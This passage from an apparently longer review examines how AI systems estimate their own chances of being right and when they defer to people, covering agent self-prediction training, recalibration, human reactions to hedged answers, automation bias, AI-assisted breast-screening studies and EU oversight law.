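Agents need a forecast of whether they will succeed, because someone must decide whether to let them continue. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained agents based on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to state, with every action, the probability that the whole attempt would succeed. The reward at each step was 1 minus the squared difference between the stated probability and the final outcome. The agents did text-based household tasks, played text adventures and shopped on a simulated website.

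In the first experiment, on recorded attempts, training raised the agent's AUROC from near chance to 0.68 on household tasks, 0.72 on adventures and 0.85 on shopping. A predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output did better than the trained agent on household tasks (0.79) and adventures (0.86), but worse on shopping (0.80).

Such a predictor can do well because failed attempts often go on longer. Suppose one attempt succeeds after 10 steps and another fails after 50, and a rule lowers its confidence at each step regardless of how the attempt is going. If every step counts as a separate case, this rule gets an AUROC of 0.90, mainly because steps 11 to 50 all come from the failure. Over the first three steps alone, it scores 0.5, so results from early steps are a fairer test.

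Hathidara then trained agents on their own live attempts at the household tasks, using four versions of the calibration reward. Over the first three steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, compared with 0.71 for a control that rewarded only the correct format. The agents could not have achieved this gain by counting steps.

A high overall AUROC could, however, come from recognising hard tasks or from recognising attempts that are going badly. As with the claims in long answers, if the agent gives every attempt at a task the same confidence, the overall AUROC can be high while the AUROC within each task is only 0.5.

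| AUROC on household tasks, first three steps | Untrained | After calibration training |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts together | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Between tasks | 0.83 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Within the same task | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |

The measured improvement was mostly in recognising which tasks the agent would fail, and it appeared from the first step. No version got detectably better at telling successful attempts from failed ones on the same task. This is weak evidence against any gain, because the comparison could use only the 7 to 13 tasks on which both the trained and the untrained agent sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. In the text adventures, the AUROC within tasks rose by 0.07 over the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over whole attempts.

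An agent that can rank tasks by how likely it is to succeed helps a manager decide at the start which ones to give to a person. Deciding when to abandon an attempt and try again requires telling apart successful and failed attempts at the same task, which this training did not reliably teach.

The improvement in calibration is less impressive than it looks. Over all steps, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, as the agents' mean confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. But only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, so reporting 5.7% confidence at every step would have achieved an ECE near zero without any training.

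### Training compared with recalibration

Recalibration after training needs only a set of cases with known answers. Terven and colleagues' selector, described in the section on deferral, shows what training can add. They fitted both the recalibration and the selector to trivia questions, then tested them without refitting on NQ-Open, another set of factual questions.

| Source of confidence | Brier, trivia | AUROC, trivia | Brier, NQ-Open | AUROC, NQ-Open |
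|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own assessment | 0.314 | 0.779 | 0.544 | 0.648 |
| Same, recalibrated | 0.189 | 0.779 | 0.237 | 0.648 |
| Trained selector, recalibrated | 0.154 | 0.852 | 0.172 | 0.787 |

Recalibration produced more than three quarters of the total improvement in the Brier score on both sets. It left the AUROC unchanged because, like temperature scaling on yes/no cases, it changes the confidence scores but not their order. Fitting the same kind of formula to the selector's 8,000 training examples brought no further improvement, so the selector's advantage came from learning more about the questions and answers.

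Without that extra discrimination, the system was of little use to a user with a strict threshold. At a threshold of 0.85, the recalibrated model released 2 of 2,000 trivia answers, while the selector released 21% and was wrong on 11% of those. However, the selector's probabilities carried over to new questions less well than its ranking did. On NQ-Open, 34% of the answers it released at the same threshold were wrong, well above the 15% that the threshold allows.

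The methods also differ in how much data and training time they need. Recalibration fitted two numbers to 500 labelled answers. Each selector took about 38 minutes to train on one machine, after the model had generated the 8,000 examples. Each reinforcement-learning run took about two hours, and the changes that Terven and colleagues tested produced no consistent gain. These times apply to short answers, and training would take far longer for an agent that must finish a long task for each training example.

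Recalibration is the sensible first step when a model's confidence is generally higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but too high or too low overall. If right and wrong answers get similar confidence scores, a trained selector or probe is more useful. Training the model itself makes most sense when it also improves the answers, or when users see only the model's text and need a calibrated confidence figure in it.

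All of these methods need new labelled cases after the model changes. Zhang and colleagues found that training for accuracy raised it by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points but often weakened Llama's own confidence signals, while a probe refitted to the new model stayed comparatively stable. The labelled cases should also use the exact prompt that the system will use, because rewording it can change decisions. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the request for confidence in the same answers without changing its meaning, 4% to 9% of decisions at a threshold of 0.8 changed.

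## How people respond to expressed uncertainty and to deferred cases

A confidence figure is useful only if it changes what the reader does. Most users of language models never see one. They judge how likely an answer is to be right by reading it and its explanation.

### What readers infer from an answer

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared readers' judgements with the models' output probabilities. Each of 301 people saw 40 answers from one model, usually with an explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They did not see the model's probability. The table shows how well the readers' estimates and the models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones when the model gave its usual explanations.

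| Model and questions | AUROC, model's probability | AUROC, readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers' estimates were also less well calibrated than the models' probabilities, mainly because readers overestimated how often the models were right. The choice of questions probably exaggerates this overestimation. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right, and people used to better answers would expect higher accuracy. But overestimating every answer's chance of being correct by the same amount would not lower the AUROC.

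Longer explanations made readers more confident without making them better judges. In a second set of experiments, readers were most confident after explanations of roughly 100 words, less confident after explanations of about 25 words, and least confident after a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The average AUROC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statements.

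These experiments also varied the wording between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure", and readers were more confident in answers that were worded more confidently. To estimate the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the phrase happened to match the model's probability. In this subset, readers' calibration and discrimination were both closer to the model's. This is a simulation, because nobody used a system whose wording always matched its confidence. People who did might learn to trust the phrases more.

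However, matched wording did not help people choose better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and 82% of the time they chose the same one. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. The wording helped them tell which answers were doubtful, but they didn't know enough to replace them with better ones.

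### Cues other than words

People also infer confidence from an AI's behaviour and from what they believe about AI in general. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments with 52 to 113 people each. In most of them, participants watched another person or a machine decide which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern, then rated how confident that person or machine seemed on a scale from 0 to 100.

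Observers gave higher ratings when the choice came quickly and when it was correct. Easier images also raised the ratings, but only for correct choices. Speed is a sensible cue when judging people, who tend to hesitate when unsure. But a language model's speed can depend on server load or answer length, so it could mislead users.

In the first experiment, people rated the machine 54 on average and the person 46, although the same rules, based on real people's results, generated both sets of choices. The gap remained when the researchers replaced the picture of a robot with the words "computer algorithm". It was smaller on questions about countries' populations (63 against 59). In another experiment, people changed their own choices more often after advice from an algorithm than after equally accurate advice from a person.

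There was no overall gap when the task was naming the emotion on a face. This suggests that observers rate machines as more confident where they expect machines to be more accurate. Colombatto and Fleming tested this directly by first showing people two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. When both later performed equally well, people still rated the formerly better one higher, 59 against 55. Chatbots give people many other cues, so the size of these effects may be different for them.

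### Hedged answers

A 2023 experiment tested whether hedges make people more careful. The 404 participants answered eight yes/no medical questions and could search the internet. Most also saw answers from an AI search engine that was right on half the questions. For some groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonal ("There is uncertainty, but...").

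| | No AI | AI, no hedges | AI, first-person hedges | AI, impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Searched the internet | 92.9% | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% |
| Final answer right | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced participants' agreement with the system and raised their accuracy, while the effects of impersonal hedges could be due to chance. Participants who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system in future. Even with hedges, participants did no better than those who had no AI.

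The hedges improved accuracy even though the researchers had assigned them at random, as often to right answers as to wrong ones. Because the AI was wrong half the time, any extra caution was likely to help. The next table shows the cases separately.

| Share of final answers that were right | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedged | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person group | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
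| Impersonal group | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

A first-person hedge lowered users' accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. If these effects stayed the same for a better AI, random first-person hedges would stop helping once the AI was right about 74% of the time. Random impersonal hedges would stop helping at about 57%, and would lower accuracy by about 9 points if the AI was right 90% of the time. These rough estimates show why hedges must appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones to help users of an accurate system.

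### Marking the doubtful parts

A single hedge doesn't show which part of an answer is doubtful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three ways of showing uncertainty in answers to medical questions: a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, and red shading on individual words. The 192 participants saw identical answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong, with one of these displays or with no uncertainty shown.

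No display reliably improved accuracy. The shaded words made people agree with the AI more often. The scores for the whole answer and for each step did not increase agreement, but they lowered people's confidence in their own answers. The scores for each step also led people to check fewer outside sources, perhaps because studying a diagram of the argument felt like checking it.

The word shading came from output probabilities, while the model stated the other scores itself, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of finer detail from the effect of a different measure. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that each level of detail needs its own method in practice. They also didn't select answers for accurate uncertainty scores, and inaccurate scores are unlikely to help people find the mistakes.

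### When wrong advice replaces "I don't know"

AI advice can also affect whether a person answers at all. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose questions that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. Participants could decline to answer, and some could consult the model.

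Everyone received a base payment of £0.30. In the last three experiments, half the participants also earned $0.10 for each right answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one and received nothing for declining. Each table cell shows the result without AI, then with it.

| Experiment | People | "I don't know", no stakes | "I don't know", stakes | Right, no stakes | Right, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
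| 1a | 314 | 36% → 6% | | | |
| 1b | 310 | 44% → 3% | | | |
| 2 | 812 | 17% → 1% | 21% → 2% | 28% → 10% | 33% → 17% |
| 3 | 843 | 32% → 2% | 41% → 8% | 28% → 11% | 27% → 16% |
| 4 | 853 | 35% → 1% | 39% → 7% | 27% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

In experiment 4 the advice appeared automatically, and the effect was about as large as when people had to ask for it. The stakes made people rely on the advice less. In experiment 2, for example, they asked for it on an average of 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4.

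Only experiment 2 measured confidence. Without stakes, confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a scale from 0 to 100. News reports such as *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, by Constantin (2026), pair this rise with the fall from 44% to 3%, which comes from a different experiment. Where people rated their confidence, "I don't know" answers fell from 17% to 1%. Asking for a rating may have encouraged people to guess.

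Because the advice was nearly always wrong, the experiments cannot show how AI affects accuracy in ordinary use. An accurate assistant would give people good reason to answer more questions. Marcoccia and colleagues say it is untested whether people would say "I don't know" as rarely if the advice were usually correct. They also tried newer models, which often answered all but the hardest question correctly.

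They argue that following such poor advice cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, but participants did not know the advice was poor. With the stakes in experiment 2, participants could expect to gain by answering if they were more than 50% confident. People with access to AI reported an average confidence of 73.5%, which implies an expected gain of 4.7 cents per question, so answering made sense given what they believed. But they were overconfident and lost about 6.4 cents per question, compared with 1.3 cents for those without AI. On this reading, people need better information about when an assistant is unreliable more than they need encouragement to admit ignorance.

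Capraro told IBM Think that people seemed to be "outsourcing the judgment altogether" instead of weighing a second opinion. The experiments did not test uncertainty labels or any other safeguard, and the paper had not yet been peer-reviewed at the time of the interview.

### Experts shown a wrong suggestion

Most people in these experiments had little knowledge of their own. A deferred case should go to someone who knows more, but experts also follow wrong suggestions, a tendency called automation bias. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggested grades that supposedly came from an AI. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong.

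| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience gave some protection, but even the most experienced group was wrong 55% of the time after a bad suggestion, compared with 18% after a good one. The reviewer's error rate in the deferral rule therefore depends on the suggestions the reviewer sees, so a hospital has to measure it with the same display that its staff will use.

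Experts can also give a system too little weight. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues reported in 2023 that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' assessments of chest X-rays on average. The radiologists gave the predictions less weight than their own impressions and treated the two as independent, although both came largely from the same image. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless such mistakes can be corrected, it is usually better to have either the radiologist or the AI assess a case alone than to have the radiologist use AI help.

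Accountability may reduce automation bias. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who had to answer for their accuracy accepted fewer wrong recommendations. They compare this with the effect of the stakes in their own study.

### Whether the reviewer should see the system's guess

The system's guess on a deferred case is unusually likely to be wrong, so showing it to the reviewer is risky. Suppose a reviewer working alone gets 80 of 100 deferred yes/no cases right, the system's guesses are right on 60, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 44 cases, with the reviewer right on 32 and the system right on 12. If the reviewer sees the guesses first and adopts the system's answer in a quarter of the disagreements, 8 right answers become wrong and 3 wrong ones become right, so the total falls from 80 to 75.

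The guess can still be useful after the reviewer has decided. In the same example, a second look at the 44 disagreements could catch 12 of the reviewer's 20 errors. Comparing the two answers won't reveal the other 8, because the guess is wrong in those cases too. The second look also takes time, and a reviewer who knows the guess is coming may put less effort into the first decision.

In a 2022 study using photographs from wildlife cameras, Elizabeth Bondi and colleagues varied whether participants learned that the AI system had deferred and whether they saw its prediction. Participants were more accurate when they learned of the deferral but did not see the prediction. The notice may have prompted them to look carefully without suggesting an answer. The result may not carry over to experts with heavy caseloads, but the test is easy enough to repeat with the reviewers and cases of any particular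 system.

### Vigilance when the mix of cases changes

A system that settles the easy cases changes the mix of cases its reviewers see, and people are more likely to miss things that occur rarely. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for tools in cluttered images similar to X-rays of luggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and are more willing to answer that nothing is there.

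Deferral can strengthen or weaken this effect. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 scans show a disease, and a system keeps 900 scans it judges clear and defers the other 100, including 8 of the 10 diseased ones. The share of diseased scans among those the reviewer sees rises from 1% to 8%, which should reduce misses but may also lead to more false alarms. If the system also settles the obvious disease cases and defers mostly healthy scans that look slightly odd, disease may become rarer among the scans the reviewer sees, and misses should rise.

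Giving reviewers only hard cases is likely to cause other problems. Each case takes longer, so a reviewer who manages 100 mixed cases a day may not manage 100 deferred ones, and tired reviewers may start to accept whatever suggestion is on the screen. Reviewers also stop seeing the routine cases that help them remember what is normal. A manager can check for these problems by mixing in cases with known answers and tracking how many the reviewer gets wrong as the shift goes on.

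### People and machines together

A person assisted by a machine often does worse than the better of the two would alone. In the hedging experiment, people got 74% right on their own and the AI got 50%, but people with unhedged AI answers got 64%. In Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments, people with GPT-3.5 got 51% right, compared with 52% for the model alone. With PaLM 2 the figures were 45% and 47%.

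In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and also found that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to gain when people were more accurate than the AI, and to lose when the AI was more accurate. One likely reason is that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule advice. The hedging experiment is an exception, since people alone were more accurate than the AI but still lost accuracy by consulting it.

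These results concern people who see advice on every case. They are weaker evidence about deferral, where people can decide the cases left to them without having to judge how much weight to give the machine's advice.

### A number, a phrase or nothing

Researchers disagree about whether a system should express its uncertainty as a number, in words or not at all. A number is precise, and developers can recalibrate it against past results, but it does not necessarily help people make better decisions. Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found in 2020 that displaying confidence scores helped people trust a model more when its score was higher, but did not improve the accuracy of the decisions they made with it. In Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, a score for the whole answer had no reliable effect on accuracy either.

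Phrases that express uncertainty fit into ordinary conversation, and Steyvers and colleagues' simulation suggests that readers understand them well enough to benefit. But near-synonyms can have very different effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on answers that began with particular phrases.

| Phrase | Reliance |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
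| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |

All the figures are multiples of 4%, so each may rest on as few as 25 responses, and small differences mean little. But the gap between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" is large. A developer who uses phrases to express confidence could choose three or four that people clearly tell apart, and match each to a measured success rate.

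Showing nothing avoids misleading people with a badly calibrated figure and avoids the loss of trust that first-person hedges caused. But people still judge the AI by the length of its explanation, the speed of its reply and their beliefs about machines, and these led them to overestimate it in most of the experiments above. The argument for showing nothing is strongest in deferred cases, where the reviewer can form an independent view and the system's guess is weak.

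Much of the disagreement between these studies may arise because participants had different ways to act on a warning. Steyvers and colleagues' participants had to rely on their own knowledge, and better wording did not change their accuracy. Participants in the hedging experiment could search the internet, and first-person hedges raised their accuracy by 9 points. Villavicencio and colleagues' participants could also search, but their accuracy did not reliably improve, so access to other sources is not enough by itself. The display also has to lead people to use those sources, and in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, showing scores for each reasoning step discouraged people from using them.

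## Deferral in use: breast screening, software agents and the law

Breast screening is one of the few settings where researchers can judge deferral by what later happened to people. A biopsy shows whether a suspicious finding was cancer, and cancer registries record tumours in women whose scans had looked clear. In much of Europe two radiologists read every scan, so an AI system has to match a high standard but could save them a lot of reading.

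CoDoC chooses between the AI's reading and the clinicians'. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues describe it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2022), and a journal version followed in 2023. In Germany's PRAIM study, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues observed software that labels some scans normal and warns radiologists about others. They describe the study in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025). In Sweden's MASAI trial, a risk score determines whether one or two radiologists read a scan. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues report the trial's screening results in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (2025).

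In table cells with two figures, the first is the result with AI and the second is the result with ordinary double reading. A false positive is a woman recalled for more tests who does not have cancer. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones.

| | CoDoC, UK data | PRAIM | MASAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of study | Simulation on past cases | Observational study | Randomised trial |
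| Women | 25,856 | 461,818 | 105,915 |
| Cancers found | 68.3% and 67.6% of all cancers | 6.7 and 5.7 per 1,000 women | 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women |
| False positives per 1,000 women | about 31 and 38 | about 31 and 33 | about 15 in both groups |
| Readings by radiologists | 0.7 and 2.1 per scan | Two per scan in both groups | 44% fewer with AI |
| Scans the AI decided alone | About two-thirds, in simulation | None | None |

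### CoDoC: a learned choice between two readings

CoDoC is an add-on that applies learning to defer to an existing diagnostic AI without changing the AI's model. As Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) explain in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, it needs the AI's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and whether the patient had the disease for each past case. It uses these to estimate whether the AI or the clinicians did better at each confidence score. It then defers a new case to a clinician if the score falls where clinicians did better, typically in the middle of the scale.

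Suppose 1,000 past scans scored around 0.4 and 10 of them showed cancer. The AI calls all 1,000 clear, so it misses 10 cancers and raises no false alarms. The clinicians found 6 of the cancers but recalled 40 healthy women. Deferring such scans is better only if finding 6 more cancers is worth 40 needless recalls. The user decides this in advance by choosing how much weight to give to finding cancers and to clearing healthy women. The score doesn't have to be calibrated, because CoDoC uses only the record of past cases with similar scores and never treats 0.4 as a 40% chance of cancer.

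The UK test covered women screened at two English centres between 2012 and 2015. Of these women, 414 had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. Dvijotham and colleagues report that CoDoC found as many cancers as double reading did, with 25% fewer false positives. But the reduction calculated from the rates they list is about 20%, from roughly 990 women with false positives to 790.

With a different setting, CoDoC found 71.0% of cancers instead of 67.6%, but the share of healthy women recalled rose from 3.9% to 4.9%, about a quarter more false positives. Dvijotham and colleagues still class this as "non-inferior" on false positives because their test allowed the rate to rise by up to five percentage points, more than the clinicians' entire false-positive rate.

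No patient's care depended on CoDoC in any of these tests. The simulation used opinions that clinicians had given in ordinary practice, and assumed they would have read a scan the same way if it had reached them as a deferred case. As discussed in the previous section, this assumption may be wrong, because a reader who sees only difficult scans may tire sooner or raise more false alarms. Google funded the work and employed most of the team.

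CoDoC does not always help. Dvijotham and colleagues also tried it with five commercial systems that decide from a chest X-ray who needs a tuberculosis test, using data from Dhaka. It reduced false positives for three systems but not for the two best ones. To find out whether a better deferral rule could have helped those two, the researchers let CoDoC train on the test cases and defer in up to ten ranges of scores. Even with this unfair advantage, it brought almost no improvement. Both systems were much more accurate than the radiologists, so deferring to the radiologists was worthwhile at hardly any score. A hospital could run the same check on its own past cases before it pays for a deferral system.

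### PRAIM: confident normals and a late warning

The AI in PRAIM tagged 57% of scans as normal, rated 1.5% highly suspicious and gave no opinion on the rest. Two radiologists read every scan, including those tagged normal. If a radiologist using the AI software judged a highly suspicious scan to be clear, the software showed a warning, marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again. Because the warning came after the radiologist's own judgement, it was less likely to cause automation bias than a suggestion shown at the start.

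Radiologists saw this warning on 2,233 scans and changed their assessment on 1,077 of them. These second looks led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about one in eight of the cancers found in the AI group. It will take two to three years of follow-up to learn how many of the 1,156 rejected warnings were right.

The comparison between the groups is less secure because radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each scan, and they could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the scans tagged normal with the AI software, then switched to their usual software for the harder ones. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving the most weight to scans that were about equally likely to be in either group, given the AI's tag and the radiologists involved.

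| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, uncorrected | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, corrected | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, uncorrected | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, corrected | 37.4 | 38.3 |

More than half of the gain in detection comes from the correction, and without it the AI group had more recalls. The correction is reasonable, and the result held up under several other methods. In one check, the researchers replaced the AI with a sham intervention, which should show no effect. The difference was close to zero (0.8%), but the margin was about 11 points either way, so a bias of several per cent is still possible. The team included employees of Vara, which sells the software.

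Eisemann and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged normal. Radiologists would have done 57% fewer readings, recalls would have been 15% lower than in the control group, and detection would still have been 16.7% higher. But this calculation counts a cancer as missed only if a radiologist found it among the tagged scans. There were 20 such cancers among about 155,000 scans in the AI group.

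The true number of misses could be higher, because the tag may have made radiologists less attentive. They spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged normal and 30 seconds on scans without an AI opinion. In the control group, where nobody used the AI software, radiologists found 25 cancers among about 107,000 scans that the AI had classed as normal, or 2.3 per 10,000, compared with 1.3 in the AI group. The numbers are small and the groups were not random, so the difference is only weak evidence that the tag led to missed cancers. Still, it is a reason not to let the AI clear scans alone based on a study in which the radiologists checking its classifications had already seen them.

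### MASAI: one reader or two

The MASAI system gives each scan a score from 1 to 10, set so that about a tenth of scans get each score. A score of 10 therefore places a scan among the most suspicious tenth but does not give the probability of cancer. One radiologist read the scans with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a 10. The system also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists had instructions to turn the marks on only after reading the scan themselves. The AI did not clear or recall anyone by itself, but its scores determined who got a second reader, and most women did not.

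A computer randomly assigned women to AI-supported or ordinary screening, so the trial avoids the selection problem in PRAIM. Screening found 338 cancers and produced 772 false positives in the AI group, compared with 262 and 765 in the control group. Radiologists did 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the control group. The trial tested the scores and the marks together, so it cannot show how much each contributed to the extra detection.

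Finding more cancers at screening does not always help, because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This 12% reduction could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial ruled out a 20% increase, as the researchers had set out to do, but it did not establish whether AI reduces interval cancers.

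These rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer were diagnosed between screenings. Chance may explain part of the difference. Some of the extra tumours would probably have been found at a later screening, and others might never have caused symptoms. Finding harmless tumours also raises sensitivity (the share of all cancers that screening found), so its rise from 73.8% to 80.5% may overstate the benefit.

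The radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read for, so the same people read for both groups, but they knew which group they were reading for. Fourteen of the sixteen had more than five years of experience, and all the scans came from one make of machine in one region of Sweden. A single reader with less experience might miss more of the cancers that get low scores.

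### How often software agents ask for help

Evidence on software agents in use comes mostly from the companies that sell them, because only they can see the records. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported how people work with Claude Code, its programming agent. New users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9% (a turn is the work the agent does between receiving an instruction and stopping). Experienced users also let the agent act without step-by-step approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. They seem to have moved from checking every action to watching the agent and interrupting it.

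On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it, but many of its stops had purposes other than deferral. The most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Another 12% of stops were to request missing passwords or access, which an agent needs however sure it is of the work. Anthropic used its own model to classify the records, and outsiders cannot check them.

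The number of questions an agent asks is much weaker evidence than the outcome of its tasks. The table shows two imaginary agents that each receive 100 tasks and would fail 20 of them without help.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Stops to ask | 20 tasks | 20 tasks |
| Would have failed those tasks | 15 | 4 |
| Fails tasks it finishes alone | 5 of 80 | 16 of 80 |

Both agents stop equally often, but B's questions are no better timed than random ones. To tell the agents apart, one has to know what would have happened without the question. One could copy the workspace whenever an agent asks, let the agent continue in the copy without an answer and test the result, much as Zong and colleagues made models give a best guess after abstaining. One also has to check the tasks on which the agent asked nothing. These may have gone badly even if users did not complain, particularly since agents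 in tests greatly overestimated their own success.

Interruptions are just as hard to interpret. A user may step in because the agent has made a mistake, because it is slow or because the user has changed their mind. In Anthropic's figures, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in about a third of interruptions.

In an independent experiment, Sanidhya Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2025) gave agents software problems with important details removed. The agents struggled to tell these from fully specified problems, but their work improved considerably when they asked questions.

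### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act (2024) imposes special duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at a school, and AI in many products that need safety approval under other laws. An amending law of 2026, the Omnibus, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A programming agent is not high-risk merely because it writes software, so most of the agents in Anthropic's data would fall outside these rules.

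Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, stay aware of automation bias (which the Act names), and override or stop them. The article does not require a person to decide every case. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

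Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout a system's life, and the provider must declare in the instructions both the level and the metrics used. Neither Article 14 nor Article 15 requires a confidence figure, calibrated or not. The providers of systems A and B from the first section could both truthfully declare an accuracy of 70%, although only B's confidence shows which answers to check. A provider could choose to declare a calibration measure as well. The text leaves open whether Article 14 implies some duty of calibration. A regulator might decide that it does, since it would be hard to argue that users can interpret a system's output correctly if answers given with 99% confidence are right only 70% of the time.

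Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. When the exception is based on a contract or the person's agreement, the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on health data.

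In a deferral system, this rule applies to the cases the machine decides. If a lender's system approves or refuses the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to staff, the applicants with clear cases are subject to a solely automated decision. The machine's confidence makes no legal difference, so Article 22 covers a refusal at 99.9% confidence as well as one at 51%.

Adding a person who only signs off the result does not avoid the rule either. European data protection authorities expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further, ruling in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The radiologists in PRAIM and MASAI would meet the standard for reviewers more easily than a clerk with a few seconds for each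 file. Yet a reviewer can meet the legal standard and still follow wrong suggestions, so compliance is not evidence that oversight works.

### Monitoring and reviewer capacity

A threshold that worked in a trial can fail at a new site. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past scans from the British health service, followed by a trial run at 12 sites in which the AI did not affect anyone's care. The new scans differed from the old ones, and the thresholds needed recalibrating. Running a system silently before it goes live can reveal such problems before they affect patients, as the hospital tests of the sepsis model also showed.

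Software updates can have a similar effect. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the version used in MASAI with a newer one, on Norwegian data. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. An update may well improve the model, but it changes what a score means, so someone has to check the threshold again.

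It takes years to learn cancer outcomes, but an unusual number of deferrals can signal a problem the same day. If a system usually defers 100 of 1,000 scans a day, the number will normally vary by chance between about 80 and 120. A day with 160 deferrals suggests a change in the scans, the equipment or the software.

Such a change also affects the reviewers' workload, especially when the system normally decides most cases alone. In MASAI, 90% of scans get one reader and the rest get two, an average of 1.1 readings per scan. If the share of top scores doubled to 20%, the average would rise to 1.2, or 9% more work. In its UK simulation, CoDoC deferred about a third of scans to double reading and decided the rest alone. If it deferred half, the number of readings would rise by 50%. A programme that had already cut its staff to match the simulation could not cope. Programmes whose systems decide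 more cases alone therefore need more spare reading capacity for days when deferrals rise.

### Auditing the cases that nobody sees

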